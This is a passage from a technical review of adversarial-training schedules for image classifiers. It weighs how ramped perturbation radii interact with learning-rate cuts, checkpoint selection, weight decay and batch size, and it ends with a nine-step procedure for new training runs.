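The linear ramp reaches 8/255 only when the learning rate has fallen to 1% of its starting value, so the network can hardly adapt to the target radius. This might explain the network's high clean accuracy and slightly lower accuracy under AutoAttack. A ramp of the same length with later learning-rate cuts could give quite different results.

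*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that robust test error on CIFAR-10 dips briefly after the first learning-rate cut and then rises as the network overfits. The schedules that peak at epoch 70 train at radii from 6.86/255 to 10.29/255 when this cut happens, so their results may depend on the timing of the cut as much as on the peak. A smoother learning-rate schedule would avoid the sudden cut, but in that paper's experiments, the best robust error was higher with every smoother schedule than with the stepwise one.

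The fine-tuning grid has a similar problem. The learning rate falls throughout each run, so a ramp that ends earlier gives the network both more epochs at the full radius and a higher learning rate during them. Either could explain the gain in robust accuracy.

In the CIFAR-10 grid, the margin threshold doubles at epoch 75 in all ten settings, so the change does not directly favour any schedule. But it comes five epochs after the latest peaks, at epoch 70, and could partly offset the drop in the cap from 10/255 or 12/255 to 8/255. The advantage of peaking at epoch 70 might disappear with a constant threshold.

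Checkpoint selection can also affect the comparison. Ye and colleagues evaluate the saved network with the highest validation accuracy under PGD-10, but they do not report which epochs the selected networks came from. If the network selected for the linear ramp that ends at epoch 70 came from epoch 65, it would never have trained at 8/255.

PGD-10 can also favour the wrong network. Debenedetti and colleagues found that a large transformer trained with a one-step attack scored 52.22% under PGD-10, while a medium-sized one scored 51.50%. The order reversed under the first attack in AutoAttack, where the large network scored 46.14% and the medium one 47.58%. In their own runs, they selected checkpoints with a one-step attack, which is even weaker than PGD-10. Ngnawé and colleagues avoid the problem by testing the network from the last epoch, because they saw almost no robust overfitting in fine-tuning.

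Both grids also keep the optimiser's settings fixed while the schedule varies. In fine-tuning, the search for a learning rate and weight decay covered only fixed-radius training, so every ramp in the Cars grid uses values chosen for a fixed radius. A ramp might do better with its own learning rate, which might change the best end epoch.

The CIFAR-10 grid uses a weight decay of 0.0002. Pang and colleagues found that 0.0005 gave better robustness, even when they cut the learning rate early to limit overfitting. They also found that doubling the batch size from 128 to 256 without adjusting the learning rate lowered a wide residual network's accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.60% to 52.90%. This 3.70-point loss is far larger than any difference between schedules in the grid's PGD-20 results. With a better weight decay, the small gains from an overshoot could change or disappear.

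### A procedure for a new run

The evidence supports the following procedure, although several steps rest on a single experiment or none.

1. Set the target to the test radius and train a fixed-radius baseline first. Tune its learning rate, weight decay and batch size, because these can matter more than the schedule.
2. Check when the baseline starts to learn. If a residual network trains normally from scratch, expect a ramp to improve clean accuracy at most. If accuracy stays near chance for many epochs, a ramp is likely to help much more.
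3. When training from scratch, start the ramp at epoch 0. A 20-epoch ramp is a reasonable first choice for a small transformer on a dataset of about the size of 100 ImageNet classes. Adjusting the length to the number of images seen is plausible but untested.
4. When fine-tuning an ordinary backbone, keep the radius at zero for the first quarter of the run and reach the target at three quarters. Ngnawé and colleagues tested this in 30 settings at each of two radii. If robustness at the target matters most, try ending the ramp at 60% of the run, which has worked for Swin on Cars but is untested elsewhere. Avoid a sudden jump to the full radius.
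5. When fine-tuning a robust backbone, keep the radius fixed if robust accuracy is the priority. A ramp without a clean phase might preserve more of the backbone's robustness, but this is untested.
6. Consider a peak of 1.25 times the target only if accuracy under AutoAttack matters more than clean accuracy. The published grid covers only CIFAR-10 with interpolation, and an overshoot is untested in fine-tuning.
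7. Delay the first large cut in the learning rate until the radius has been at the target for several epochs. This is untested as a way to improve a ramp, but it would at least separate the two effects.
8. Save candidate checkpoints only after the ramp has reached the target, and choose between them with a stronger attack than PGD-10, such as APGD at the test radius. The benefit of this rule for ramped training is also untested.
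9. Give the ramp its own search for a learning rate, with the same budget as the baseline's. Then train both with at least three seeds and compare them under AutoAttack, on test images that played no part in choosing the schedule.
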